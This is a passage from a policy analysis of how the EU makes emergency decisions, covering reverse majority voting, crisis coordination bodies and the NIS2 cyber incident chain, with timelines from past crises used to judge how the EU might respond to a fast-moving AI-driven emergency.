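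The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, also began as a separate treaty. It can approve emergency loans with 85% of the votes instead of unanimously, but Germany, France and Italy each hold more than 15%, so each has a veto. Governments can't use a separate treaty to override EU law, so they could pool experts or money for AI emergencies this way but couldn't suspend the AI Act. *EU Emergency*, by Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley, treats the rescue fund as an exception, because the EU has otherwise nearly always responded to crises since 2008 within its own treaties. All three worked in the Commission's legal service when they wrote it, and the service has an interest in the EU using its own treaties.

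A smaller group can also go ahead inside the EU through *enhanced cooperation*, which is meant as a last resort. It requires at least nine member states, a Commission proposal, Parliament's consent and a Council vote. In January 2013, eleven governments got permission to use it for a tax on financial transactions, but they never agreed on the tax. A smaller group's ban on an AI activity would also have the same weakness as a national ban, since the activity could move to a neighboring country.

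### Changing the default

Governments can also change what happens when they don't agree. Under *reverse majority voting*, a proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it. The EU adopted this procedure in 2011 for fining euro countries that break its budget rules. The Commission recommends a fine, which stands unless the Council votes it down within ten days.

If each government independently has an even chance of supporting or opposing a measure, the chance that at least 15 of 27 support it is about 35%, while the chance that fewer than 15 oppose it is about 65%. The population rule widens the gap because it makes both approval and rejection harder. Governments that don't answer hold up an ordinary vote but help a measure pass under reverse voting.

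A ten-day window is still too long for a fast crisis, because harm that doubles every three days grows tenfold in that time. An emergency version would have to let the measure take effect at once and let the Council revoke it afterwards. The asset freeze now works roughly this way, continuing until a qualified majority ends it. Previously, it would have lapsed if any government had refused to renew it.

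Reverse voting works only if the Commission is willing to act first. When Spain and Portugal missed their budget targets, the Commission recommended in July 2016 that they pay no fine. Reverse voting also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a federation that has acted on a false alarm needs a large majority to undo the measure.

### Do crises break deadlock?

The EU's record suggests that a severe crisis can itself create ways out of the trap. Falkner (2016) summarised a project that compared nine EU policies during the crises of those years. Every policy came under pressure, and many changed substantially. The project found that the EU gained many new tasks, and it found no case in which powers went back to national governments. National governments led the immediate crisis management, but the EU's central institutions still mattered.

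The clearest escapes from the trap were in banking and economic policy. *The EU's problem-solving capacity and legitimacy in a crisis context* (2016) points out that governments had blocked important reforms in these fields for years, then agreed to them in the middle of the euro crisis. Scharpf's idea of a default condition offers an explanation. Doing nothing had once meant keeping the old rules, but now it meant risking the currency, so governments could prefer even a deal they disliked.

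Governments still avoided their deepest disagreements. They handed decisions to independent bodies, left difficult clauses vague, and tightened the rules for national budgets instead of creating a large common budget. This got them out of deadlock but left the same arguments to resurface in the next crisis.

Not every crisis has this effect. *Crisis Policymaking in the EU* compares the refugee crisis of 2015–16 with the COVID-19 pandemic. Executives dominated both, but policymaking was more consensual and effective during the pandemic. The study attributes this largely to the nature of each crisis, probably because the virus threatened every country while refugees arrived mainly in a few. An AI-driven attack on networks everywhere would resemble the pandemic in this respect, but a failure confined to one country's hospitals might not. Even in the favourable cases, the reforms took months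 or years, so relying on a crisis to prompt reform is a poor substitute for already having the necessary powers.

### The case against government by emergency

The political theorist Jonathan White makes the broadest objection to these ways out. In *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) he describes a style of government in which leaders justify unusual measures as necessary responses to urgent threats. In a state, a known authority can usually declare an emergency and end it. In the EU, power shifts among summits, finance ministers, the Commission and the ECB, often informally, and voters can't easily tell who is responsible or when the emergency is over. Parliaments receive decisions that have already been made, and opponents of a measure are accused of endangering everyone.

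*Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, examines what happens to such powers later in the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the EU. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the WHO advised against travel to affected areas without clear authority from its members. Two years later, they wrote much of this authority into its rules. Other emergency powers shrink again. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the outcome depends on whether an institution can persuade others that its powers were necessary and proportionate. This is a weak safeguard for AI, because when a preventive measure works, no disaster occurs to show that it was needed.

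The reply is that requiring unanimity also harms people, and those harmed by a blocked decision didn't consent to the block. Scharpf's *Problem-solving effectiveness and democratic accountability in the EU* observes that the EU mostly avoids trouble over its legitimacy because its policies have broad support among governments. But requiring that support means that problems no country can solve alone may go unsolved when governments disagree. Without an EU measure, national executives also tend to act alone, not necessarily with more parliamentary control. *The emergency lane*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, describes how governments closed borders and banned exports of medical goods early in the pandemic. It recommends giving the EU standing powers to relax its procedures in an emergency.

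The reply justifies a fast decision, but not a power without an end date. The Council could have denied Hungary and Slovakia a veto over the Russian assets without an open-ended freeze, by setting an expiry date and letting a qualified majority renew the freeze. Instead, the regulation has the Commission review the freeze every year, for the first time by 31 December 2026, and gives Parliament no vote. Under rules amended in 2024, Parliament can ask the Commission to justify using Article 122 and, from three months after a measure takes effect, to explain why the measure is still needed. A binding vote at that point would not delay the initial response.

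## The EU's machinery for coordinating an emergency

Governments can vote quickly under Article 122 once the Commission has written a proposal and everyone roughly agrees on what is happening, but neither is likely in the first hours of a crisis. The EU has therefore built up arrangements for sharing reports, matching offers of help and convening ministers, often adding one after a bad experience.

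Most of these arrangements can convene governments within hours or days, but very few can order anyone to act. News reports that the EU has "activated" a crisis mechanism make it sound as if an order has been given, when officials may only have started writing joint reports.

### The Council's crisis meetings

The broadest arrangement is the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), which the Council created in 2013 and put on its present legal footing in 2018. It covers crises from any cause whose impact is so wide, or political significance so great, that governments need to coordinate at the top. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, Ireland in the second half of 2026, decides whether to activate it. Any other government can request activation, but the presidency can refuse. However, the IPCR activates automatically if a government invokes the solidarity clause,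 Article 222 of the treaty, after a terrorist attack or a disaster.

The IPCR has three levels. In monitoring mode, officials post existing reports on a shared web platform. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also write joint assessments from whatever governments and agencies send them. Full activation adds crisis meetings to prepare proposals for ambassadors or ministers. The presidency chairs these meetings and can invite the affected governments, EU bodies and outside experts.

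According to *Crisis Management Performance and the European Union* (Boin and Rhinard, 2022), these routines can put the EU on a crisis footing within hours, partly because they give diplomats a legal basis to decide on behalf of their governments. Officials also rehearse them. A 2015 exercise simulated the hijacking of a cruise ship full of national politicians, and a 2017 exercise simulated a cyberattack that paralysed several EU institutions. The Council first used the IPCR in a real crisis in 2015, over the arrival of refugees. It has since used it for the pandemic and, according to EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026), to exchange information about interference in the 2024 European elections.

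An IPCR meeting can't compel anyone to act. Its proposals become binding only if the Council adopts them under the treaty article that covers the subject, using that article's voting rule. The IPCR therefore reduces the delay caused by 27 governments responding separately, but does little to overcome a government's objections. Activation also depends on the presidency's judgement. A presidency might hesitate because activating the IPCR would alarm the public, or because the crisis began in its own country.

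### Help on request

The civil protection mechanism, which dates from 2001, is simpler to trigger. A government that can't cope with a disaster asks for help, and nobody has to vote. The request goes to the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, where Commission staff are on duty day and night. They pass it to all the participating countries, which include several of the EU's neighbours, and match the offers to the need. The centre is also the IPCR's contact point, so someone is there to receive a warning at any hour.

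Governments register some teams with the mechanism in advance, and these teams have fixed deadlines. A medium-sized search-and-rescue team, for example, must be working in the affected country within 32 hours. But governments can keep their teams at home if they need them there. Boin and Rhinard point out that the member states own most of the resources that the EU coordinates. After bad forest fires in 2017, the EU began to build its own reserve, rescEU, which includes firefighting aircraft, medical supplies and generators. The Commission decides when to deploy it. This is one of the few powers of command in the system, and it applies only to equipment that the EU pays for.

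In an AI crisis, the mechanism would help with the consequences. If an attack cut off a region's electricity, the centre could find generators for its hospitals but could do nothing about the AI system that caused the blackout.

### The cyber chain

The EU's arrangements for cyberattacks are more elaborate, and an AI crisis that spread through computer networks would probably trigger them first. The lowest level is national. Under the NIS2 directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law, every member country must have at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing must report significant incidents to a CSIRT or another national authority. The national teams form a network to exchange technical details, such as the traces a particular attacker leaves.

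EU-CyCLONe sits above this network. It deals with large-scale incidents, meaning those that one country can't handle alone or that have a significant impact on at least two. Its members are officials from the national authorities that manage cyber crises, and the Commission takes part when such an incident threatens essential services. The members assess how badly each country is affected, coordinate their responses and prepare options for politicians. National governments started EU-CyCLONe in 2020, and NIS2 made it permanent.

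The Council's cyber crisis blueprint of June 2025 sets out who should do what, from preparation to recovery, and how these groups should work with each other, the IPCR and NATO. It replaced a Commission plan from 2017. It is a recommendation, so governments are not legally required to follow it.

In a cyber emergency, national authorities hold the powers to command. NIS2 requires each country to let its authorities give critical organisations binding instructions, with a deadline, on how to prevent or repair an incident. The EU mostly provides help. Since 2025, governments have been able to call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident-response firms under contract, and they should get an answer within 48 hours.

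### One attack, from the first alert to the ministers

Suppose attackers use an AI agent to break into a Dutch company that hosts patient records for hospitals in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany. On a Saturday night the hospitals start losing access to the records.

The intruder has probably been inside for a while, perhaps for 14 days, the median that Mandiant reports. Once the company realises that it has a significant incident, it has 24 hours to send the Dutch authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due a month after the notification. The process can stall at the first step, because the deadlines don't start while engineers still think they have a faulty server. The early warning must also state whether the incident could affect other countries, which the company may not know yet.

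The Dutch team should reply to the company within 24 hours if it can. It must also inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "without undue delay", a phrase with no set time limit. The team may hold back details that touch on national security, and it may not realise that other countries are involved. Meanwhile, the Belgian and German hospitals are reporting to their own authorities, so three national teams may each have a moderately serious case on file. They find out that the cases are the same only when someone compares them in the CSIRTs network.

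The next handover, from technical staff to EU-CyCLONe, has no fixed deadline either. Officials first have to agree that the incident counts as large-scale. EU-CyCLONe's members can then hold a call the same day, but they need figures from each country on how many hospitals are down and for how long. They report to the political level, where the Irish presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR. If it does, a crisis meeting can follow within hours, and ambassadors or ministers can meet soon after.

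For example, if the early warning, the Dutch team's analysis, the comparison in the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe's assessment take a day each, and the crisis meeting and the ministers take half a day each, the ministers meet five days after the company noticed the attack. If harm doubles every three days, it roughly triples in that time, having already grown for the 14 days before anyone noticed. Getting the ministers together 12 hours sooner would cut the final harm by about 11%, while noticing the intruder a week earlier would cut it by 80%.

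The hospitals don't have to wait for the ministers. On the first day, the Dutch authorities can order the company to disconnect its servers, and every hospital can go back to paper. The EU's slow escalation process matters most when the affected country needs another country to act. If the attackers are running their agent on an Irish cloud company's machines, the Dutch authorities can't give that company orders. They have to ask the Irish authorities, who may refuse on certain grounds, such as national security. Direct contact between the two authorities would be quicker than going through Brussels, provided that each already knows whom to call.

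Uneven national preparation makes all of this less reliable. Governments had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and the following May the Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't finished. The directive's 24-hour deadline doesn't bind a company until its country has passed the law.

### The internal market law

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, has more legal force. The EU wrote it in response to the pandemic's border closures and export bans, to keep goods, services and workers moving when a crisis disrupts the single market. A board of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, advises on when to use it.

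The law provides for planning and exercises in normal times and has two levels of alert. The Council can activate *vigilance mode* if a threat could turn into a market emergency within the next six months. National authorities then monitor the supply of critical goods and services, mostly by asking companies to volunteer information. *Emergency mode* is for a crisis that is already doing severe damage to the market. The Council activates either mode by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, for up to six months at a time. The law doesn't set the Council a deadline. For the freeze on Russian assets, the Commission's proposal and the Council's decision took just under ten days.

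Emergency mode places legal limits mainly on governments, which may not, for example, stop companies from sending critical goods to another member state. The Commission gets weaker powers over companies. It can ask a manufacturer to put certain orders first, and the manufacturer can decline, but it has to deliver if it accepts. ECFR had wanted a European version of the American Defense Production Act, which lets a president put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's, but the EU's law is much weaker.

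Its use in an AI crisis would be limited. It could help if an attack disabled ports or payroll services in several countries, and it might discourage governments from closing their markets to each other's digital services in a panic. It doesn't give anyone the power to withdraw an AI model, and it leaves out semiconductors, which have their own crisis rules.

The differences between the four are easier to see side by side.

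| Arrangement | Who triggers it | How soon | What flows through it | What it can compel | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCR | Council presidency | Hours | Joint situation reports, options for ministers | Nothing | Presidency, then the Council |
| Civil protection mechanism | The affected government | Request at once, teams in a day or two | Requests and offers of help | Use of the EU's own reserve | Governments that lend teams |
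| CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe | National authorities | Same day, with no legal deadline | Technical traces, then estimates of impact | Nothing (national authorities can give orders) | Companies that report, national teams |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Council, on a Commission proposal | Probably days | Data on supplies | Governments must keep trade open | A qualified majority |

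### Whether any of them covers AI

None of the legal definitions that trigger these arrangements mentions AI. That matters less for the IPCR and the civil protection mechanism, whose definitions are broad enough to include a crisis of any origin. The cyber rules are narrower. NIS2 defines an incident as something that compromises data or the services that depend on it, so, like the Australian definition, it does not cover weapons advice from an AI system. The market law requires damage to trade, which might come only after the danger was obvious.

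A broad definition also has a drawback, because someone has to decide that an unfamiliar event qualifies. Boin and Rhinard stress that this is hard, since most crises build up slowly and the early signals are vague and contradictory. They list EU alert systems for disease outbreaks, animal diseases, nuclear emergencies and cyberattacks, each with staff who watch for that one threat. Their list, from 2022, has nothing equivalent for AI. The AI Office now receives incident reports from developers, which fills part of the gap, but none of the four arrangements has a rule on when such a report should go to the presidency or to EU-CyCLONe. Officials could pass one on by phone, but only if someone thought to do so.

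### Too many bodies, or useful slack

Hollander and van Loon (2026), in *Managing Crises, Sharing Power*, argue against the way the EU coordinates emergencies. They studied suspected sabotage of cables and other infrastructure in the Baltic Sea, the migration crisis on the border with Belarus and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They found a "jumble" of EU institutions and agencies involved in cross-border responses, only some of which governments control.

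The Baltic case most resembles a fast AI crisis, because officials may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident or an attack. Governments decide on the response to an attack through the Council, usually by unanimity, while the Commission leads on repairs and resilience. The response therefore depends on something nobody can know in the first few days. Concerns about sovereignty and intelligence make governments reluctant to let EU bodies do more. Hollander and van Loon observe that governments aren't reliably willing to share power in a crisis, when they most need to, and recommend deciding in advance who leads in which kind of crisis and setting up a permanent link between the Council, the Commission and the diplomatic service.

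An AI system that disrupted power grids would make the overlap worse. EU-CyCLONe would treat the disruption as a cyber incident, the coordination centre as a blackout, and the AI Office as a possible breach of the AI Act by the developer. All three would be right, and the presidency would have to work out which had the most complete information.

The case for loose coordination is that nobody can design a procedure for every crisis in advance. Boin and Rhinard note that crisis resources tend to be scattered in any system of government, and that responses often rely on improvisation, such as reviving an old legal instrument for a new purpose. The EU is fairly good at improvising. They judge that it acted quickly against COVID-19 after a somewhat slow start, and mobilised a wide range of resources. The EU has used the IPCR to respond to refugee arrivals, COVID-19 and election interference without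 having to rewrite it. A mechanism with a precise list of triggers would probably have missed at least one of these.

This is a good argument in slow and medium-speed crises. But improvisation takes time, and in a crisis that doubles every few hours, agreeing on who is in charge could take most of the time available. Vague rules about who may attend a crisis meeting do little harm, but a cloud company ordered to cut off a customer will want to know which law the order rests on. It seems reasonable to keep the coordination loose but settle beforehand who can give such orders in the fastest kinds of incident.

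### The Emergency Security Protocol

The latest proposal is an Emergency Security Protocol, which would give EU governments another way to convene. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed it in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, in which she listed cyberattacks, sabotage, arson and drone incursions as growing threats. "Our systems were made for a different world," she told Parliament (Martin, 2026, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes the protocol as Europe's version of Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which any ally can call for consultations if it feels threatened. Once one member state triggered the protocol, all 27 governments would meet to work out a joint response.

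Two days later, Commission spokesman Christian Wigand gave a few more details, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, doğrudan güvenlik tehdidi altındaki üyeleri için "acil istişare mekanizması" hazırlıyor*. If a country faced a direct and credible threat, the protocol would trigger urgent high-level political consultations. Help could then come from instruments that mostly exist already, including civil protection, the EU's cyber and hybrid-threat tools, rapid response teams and sanctions.

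Compared with the IPCR, the main change would be that the presidency could no longer turn down a request. That would help if the government holding the presidency were the one delaying, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of governments that must consent to a final decision. Von der Leyen did not explain what would happen once governments had met, or whether the voting rules would change. Martin notes that in the same week EU ambassadors met but failed to approve a routine six-month renewal of sanctions on Russia, because France and Slovakia wanted one billionaire taken off the list. They extended the sanctions for seven days and kept negotiating.

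EUISS, the EU's own security think tank, similarly argues that the EU does not lack procedures, because its 2022 framework for hybrid attacks already provides for coordination, a shared assessment of the threat and rapid decisions. It argues that the protocol will be useful if it connects the existing instruments and includes response options of increasing severity that officials have prepared beforehand. It does not say who would prepare those options or choose among them. The protocol would only speed up the calling of a meeting unless governments agreed on the options in advance, in which case it would start to resemble the delegated powers that let the EU deal with a failing bank overnight.

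The EU's emergency protocol for hybrid attacks isn't in force, and its text isn't public. EU defence ministers first discussed it on 28 September. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said afterwards that it was too early to tell whether a majority supported it (Κωστάκη, *Αρχική η συζήτηση για πρωτόκολλο έκτακτης ανάγκης απέναντι στις υβριδικές επιθέσεις*, 2026). The details are supposed to come with a new European Security Strategy, which the Commission moved from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. As of 2 December, the EU was still preparing the protocol, according to Kallas (Коммерсантъ, *Каллас сообщила о подготовке ЕС протокола для атак ниже порога статьи 5*, 2026).

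AI isn't among the threats von der Leyen named for the protocol, although an AI-driven cyberattack would presumably count as a cyberattack. Her AI plans are under a separate heading in the Commission's document. They include talks with the leading developers about pacing the most advanced models and work with other countries on early warning, but nothing connects that early warning to the protocol. The document also proposes a European Emergency Response Framework for migration, with its own trigger criteria.

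## How fast and how well the EU acted in past emergencies

Von der Leyen's protocol would convene governments sooner, but they have usually met quickly in past emergencies. In the eight cases below, from the refugee arrivals of 2015 to the energy crisis of 2022, ministers or national leaders met within 15 days of the triggering event. Binding decisions took between 8 and 455 days.

### Eight emergencies by date

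The table counts days from the trigger. The first effect is the earliest change for people or companies outside the institutions.

| Case | Trigger | First joint meeting | Binding decision | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Italy | Italy asks for masks, 28 February 2020 | 6 March 2020 (day 7) | EU medical reserve created, 19 March 2020 (day 20) | Medical teams and some equipment arrive, early April 2020 (about day 39) |
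| Travel in the pandemic | Germany starts border checks, 16 March 2020 | 17 March 2020 (day 1) | COVID certificate law, 14 June 2021 (day 455) | 1 July 2021 (day 472) |
| Vaccines | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 26 March 2020 (day 15) | Joint buying agreed, 18 June 2020 (day 99) | First doses, 27 December 2020 (day 291) |
| Protection for Ukrainians | Russia invades, 24 February 2022 | 27 February 2022 (day 3) | 4 March 2022 (day 8) | Same day |
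| Gas savings | Russia cuts gas through the Nord Stream pipeline, 15 June 2022 | 23 June 2022 (day 8) | 5 August 2022 (day 51) | In force 9 August 2022 (day 55) |
| Gas price cap | Record price, 26 August 2022 | 9 September 2022 (day 14) | 22 December 2022 (day 118) | In use from 15 February 2023 (day 173) |
| Oil embargo | Russia invades, 24 February 2022 | Same day | 3 June 2022 (day 99) | Ban on seaborne crude, 5 December 2022 (day 284) |
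| Refugee relocation | Shipwreck off Libya, 19 April 2015 | 23 April 2015 (day 4) | 22 September 2015 (day 156) | First transfers, 9 October 2015 (day 173) |

Choosing which event to count from takes some judgement. Nobody proposed an oil embargo on the day of the invasion, and the shipwreck, which killed about 800 people, was only one of many events behind the relocation scheme. Counting from the Commission's formal proposal gives a clearer figure for how long the decision itself took. The Council needed 2 days for temporary protection, 13 for relocation, 16 for gas savings, and 30 each for the oil embargo and the price cap. The COVID certificate, which also needed Parliament's agreement, took 89 days.

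In all six cases, roughly 70 to 90% of the time between the trigger and the decision had passed before the Commission made its proposal. Commission officials usually consult national governments first, so part of that wait is governments bargaining in private. But a faster voting rule directly shortens only the time between the proposal and the decision.

### Equipment for Italy

European health officials noticed COVID-19 early. China notified the WHO on 31 December 2019, and by 9 January the EU's disease agency, the ECDC, had published an assessment that cases in Europe were likely. But few national officials joined a meeting of the EU's Health Security Committee on 17 January, according to Boin and Rhinard. They call this the warning paradox, because the problem is usually getting politicians to recognise a threat rather than spotting it.

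The Council's presidency, then held by Croatia, started sharing information through the IPCR on 28 January, and health ministers met on 13 February, 44 days after China's notice. *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs* (Council of the European Union, 2020), a press brief, reports about 40 cases in the EU at the time of that meeting and more than 3,500 three weeks later. Reported cases therefore doubled roughly every three days, although wider testing accounts for part of the increase. The presidency moved the IPCR to full activation on 2 March. Boin and Rhinard date this step to early February, but the Council announced it in the same press brief, which called the ministers' meeting of 6 March.

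By then Italy had asked for face masks through the civil protection mechanism. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *COVID-19* recorded that the coordination centre in Brussels relayed the request to all member states. None of them offered any. On 12 March the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN prominently covered the Italian ambassador's complaint that only China had responded (*Italy criticizes EU for not responding its call for help*, 2020). CGTN had an obvious interest in the story, but Boin and Rhinard also describe the response as silence.

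Some governments went further and kept equipment from their neighbours. France requisitioned masks on 3 March, and Germany banned exports of protective equipment the next day. The Commission does have power over trade with the rest of the world, and on 14 March it required permits for exporting this equipment from the EU. This gave governments a reason to drop their restrictions on each other, since supplies could no longer leave the EU through a neighbour without a permit.

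Help took much longer to arrive. Romanian and Norwegian doctors and nurses went to Milan and Bergamo in early April, and Italy received EU-coordinated protective equipment the same week, according to The Parliament Magazine's *EU response to coronavirus pandemic was inadequate, says EU commissioner*. Boin and Rhinard date the first shipments to 21 April, the day the European Commission announced masks from Slovakia in *Coronavirus* (2020). Masks that the Commission had bought itself began to reach 17 member states and Britain on 7 May, 69 days after Italy's request.

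The EU's response to Italy's request for protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic was slow, and for the first month it clearly failed. No government vetoed help, because the EU Civil Protection Mechanism doesn't require a vote. Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, later said the Commission learned from Italy's request that the whole continent was short of protective equipment. A threat that hits every country at once gives governments a common interest in a solution, but it also leaves them with nothing to lend. Countries would probably also be unable to share specialists who can investigate an AI system, since a country that suspects its own networks are affected won't send its few experts abroad.

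The EU found it easier to agree on money. On 13 March the Commission proposed to release up to €37 billion for health systems and businesses, mostly by letting governments keep unspent EU funds that they would normally have to return. Parliament and the Council passed the proposal through the ordinary procedure by 30 March. This took 17 days, compared with an average of 639 for laws of this kind, presumably because every government gained from it.

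### Border closures and the COVID certificate

Governments can act very fast alone, as they did in March 2020. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, counted 14 member states that brought back border checks within the Schengen area, where travellers normally cross without any (*Free movement in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). The number peaked in April.

Governments closed borders quickly, but the closures often didn't make sense. Germany checked its border with Luxembourg for two months, but for the first three weeks drivers could avoid the checks by going through Belgium, whose borders with both countries were open. The ECDC advised that closures delay a virus only if they are almost total and come very early, which it thought feasible mainly for small, isolated islands. The auditors read all 150 notifications of border checks that governments sent to the Commission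 up to June 2021. None contained enough evidence that the checks were a last resort, and the Commission never asked for more.

The European Commission tried to coordinate border restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. It published guidelines on the day Germany started its checks, and a week later it set up "green lanes" for lorries, which the EU's auditors count as a major achievement. A working group of national officials met 33 times between February and September 2020. Member states promised to tell each other before introducing new restrictions, but several didn't. In October the Council adopted common criteria for travel restrictions, but only as a recommendation. Seven months later, 12 governments were still not sending the recommended regional data.

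The EU Digital Covid Certificate was different because it was binding. The Commission proposed it on 17 March 2021, negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal on 20 May, and the technical gateway went live on 1 June, according to European Sources Online. TechCentral.ie's *EU clears way for Digital Covid Certificate* (2021) reported that the presidents of the EU institutions celebrated a "record time of 62 days", but the deal came 64 days after the proposal and the law was signed after 89.

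The European Court of Auditors found in *Tools facilitating travel within the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) that governments had brought their travel rules considerably closer together within a month of the EU's COVID certificate law taking effect. All 27 member states used the certificates, and governments had issued more than 1.7 billion of them by the end of March 2022. The EU's other travel tools did much worse. Only four countries used its digital form for tracing passengers, and governments exchanged only 256 forms on the platform built for sharing them, according to the auditors' *Facilitating travel during the pandemic* (2023). The auditors blame legal worries about data protection and late delivery, since several countries already had their own forms.

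The binding law may not explain the difference between October 2020 and July 2021. When it took effect on 1 July, infections were near their lowest point of the year, much of the population had received a first vaccine dose, and southern countries badly wanted tourists, so governments might have relaxed their rules anyway. It seems safer to conclude that a common standard is easiest to introduce before countries have built their own. The EU introduced the certificate while countries were still preparing national versions, but it introduced the passenger form after national forms already existed. The certificate's legal basis expired in June 2023, and the EU has no procedure for bringing the certificate back quickly.

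### Buying vaccines

The vaccine case has the best evidence, because the European Court of Auditors compared the EU with Britain and the United States in *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). The Court dates the start of EU buying to 18 June 2020, when a steering board of the Commission and all 27 governments began work. Britain had launched its vaccine taskforce 62 days before that, and the United States had announced its programme 34 days before.

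The delay was partly legal, because the EU's emergency rules didn't allow the Commission to buy on behalf of governments until the Council changed them in April. Even then, nobody had a strategy for using the new power. Meanwhile, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had begun negotiating as a group, and on 13 June they announced a deal with AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses. Five days later, the Commission took over the deal. The four countries' head start probably saved the EU some time, and it also put pressure on the other countries to join a common scheme before the large ones bought up the supply.

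By the end of 2021 the EU had received nearly 952 million Covid-19 vaccine doses and 80% of adults were fully vaccinated, a good result for a system that didn't exist in March 2020. But the early contracts were weak. Four of the 11 exempted the company from liability for late deliveries, and none of the eight signed before a vaccine was approved gave the EU explicit priority if demand exceeded supply. Britain had priority clauses in four of its five contracts, and American law let the government put its own orders first. In the first quarter of 2021 AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses to the EU instead of 120 million.

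The Commission's main remedies for late vaccine deliveries were a lawsuit and an export permit scheme, under which it blocked one shipment. It didn't set up a manufacturing task force until February 2021, eight months after buying began. The auditors say that the late deliveries contributed to the EU's slower vaccinations that spring, but they don't estimate how much of the gap was due to the EU's late start. The contracts look at least as important, so signing two months sooner with the same clauses might have changed little.

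The EU negotiated its largest vaccine contract, for up to 1.8 billion doses from Pfizer/BioNTech, outside the agreed procedure. Von der Leyen held the preliminary talks herself in March 2021, without the joint negotiating team. The auditors asked for records of those talks and received nothing. Officials can reasonably argue for speed and confidentiality during such talks, but that doesn't explain why auditors couldn't see the records a year later.

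### Two refugee crises

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU already had a 2001 directive, written after the wars in Yugoslavia, that lets the Council declare a mass influx and grant people protection as a group, without individual asylum procedures. IEU Monitoring reports that home affairs ministers asked on 27 February 2022 for the directive to be used. The Commission made its proposal on 2 March, and the Council adopted and published the decision on 4 March, according to European Sources Online. Denmark, which has an opt-out, brought in a similar law of its own on 18 March.

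The EU acted faster here than in the other seven cases, and it also acted well. Ukrainians could live, work and go to school in the EU at once, and about four million held the status by mid-2023. Ending the protection has been harder than granting it. The directive appears to allow three years at most, but in June 2024 the European Commission proposed a fourth in its *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision extending temporary protection* (2024).

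Having the law ready does not fully explain this response, because the same directive was available in 2015, when more than a million people reached Europe, mostly by sea, and the EU did not activate it. Instead, the Commission proposed relocating asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, where they had first arrived, to other member states. One decision, for 40,000 people, passed by consensus on 14 September 2015 because it relied on numbers that governments had volunteered. The Council adopted the second, for 120,000 people, 13 days after the Commission proposed it, outvoting four governments.

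The two decisions provided for relocating 160,000 people, but governments had relocated only about 29,000 when the decisions expired in September 2017. This was partly because fewer people in Italy and Greece qualified than planned, but Hungary and Poland also took nobody. Although Poland had voted in favour, it held an election a month later, and the new government refused to carry out what the old one had agreed to. The EU decided on relocation reasonably fast once the Commission had proposed it, but the scheme mostly failed as a response to the crisis.

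The EU responded differently in 2015 and 2022 partly because of sympathy, and partly because Ukrainians were neighbours fleeing a country that Europe supported. The design of the measures also mattered, and officials have more control over that. The 2015 relocation scheme assigned a number of people to each government, so every government could see what it stood to lose. Temporary protection in 2022 set no quotas and let Ukrainians choose where to go. Because Ukrainians could already enter without a visa, refusing them temporary protection would not have kept them out, but would have left the countries next to Ukraine with an unmanageable number of asylum applications. In Scharpf's terms, the default of no agreement was worse than the decision for almost everyone.

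In 2015, without an EU agreement, each country acted alone, which suited governments that disliked relocating asylum seekers. Germany brought back checks on its border with Austria on 13 September, nine days before the vote on relocation. Six years later, Denmark, Germany, France, Austria and Sweden still had border checks that were supposed to be temporary. EU auditors found in their report on free movement that these countries had kept the checks beyond the two-year legal limit by changing the stated reason or calling an extension a new measure.

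### Gas and oil in 2022

The energy crisis allows a closer comparison because the EU made decisions about two Russian fuels under different voting rules within a few months, and Hungary objected both times.

On 4 May 2022 the Commission proposed to ban Russian oil. Sanctions need unanimity, and Hungary, which gets its oil by pipeline from Russia, refused. Leaders reached a deal on the night of 30 May by exempting pipeline oil without an end date. Hungary then insisted that the head of the Russian Orthodox Church come off the sanctions list. The Council adopted the package on 3 June, and the ban on oil arriving by sea began six months later. The veto delayed the package by about a month and led to a sizeable exemption, but most Russian oil came by sea, so the embargo still achieved its supporters' main aim.

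On 20 July the Commission proposed that every country cut its gas use by 15% over the winter. This time it used Article 122, which required only a qualified majority. Energy ministers agreed in six days, and the Council adopted the regulation on 5 August, with Hungary and Poland voting against. Hungary had no veto, but countries still bargained over the terms. Ireland, Cyprus and Malta, which had no gas connection to the rest of the EU, received exemptions, and others could claim lower targets. The Commission had wanted the power to declare an alert that would make the cuts compulsory, but ministers kept that power for the Council.

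EU gas consumption fell by 18% between August 2022 and March 2023. The regulation contributed, but extremely high gas prices and a mild winter would have reduced consumption anyway, so nobody can tell how much the voluntary target added.

The gas price cap weakens the case for majority voting. It used the same article and voting rule in the same crisis, but took more than twice as long. Gas prices peaked on 26 August at over €300 per megawatt-hour. By the end of September, a majority of governments had called for a cap, while Germany and the Netherlands worried that gas tankers would go elsewhere. The Commission, which alone could propose a cap, shared many of these doubts and waited until 22 November to do so. Its first version had such strict conditions that the August peak wouldn't have triggered it. Ministers agreed on €180 in December, when the price was around €100, and the cap was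 never triggered.

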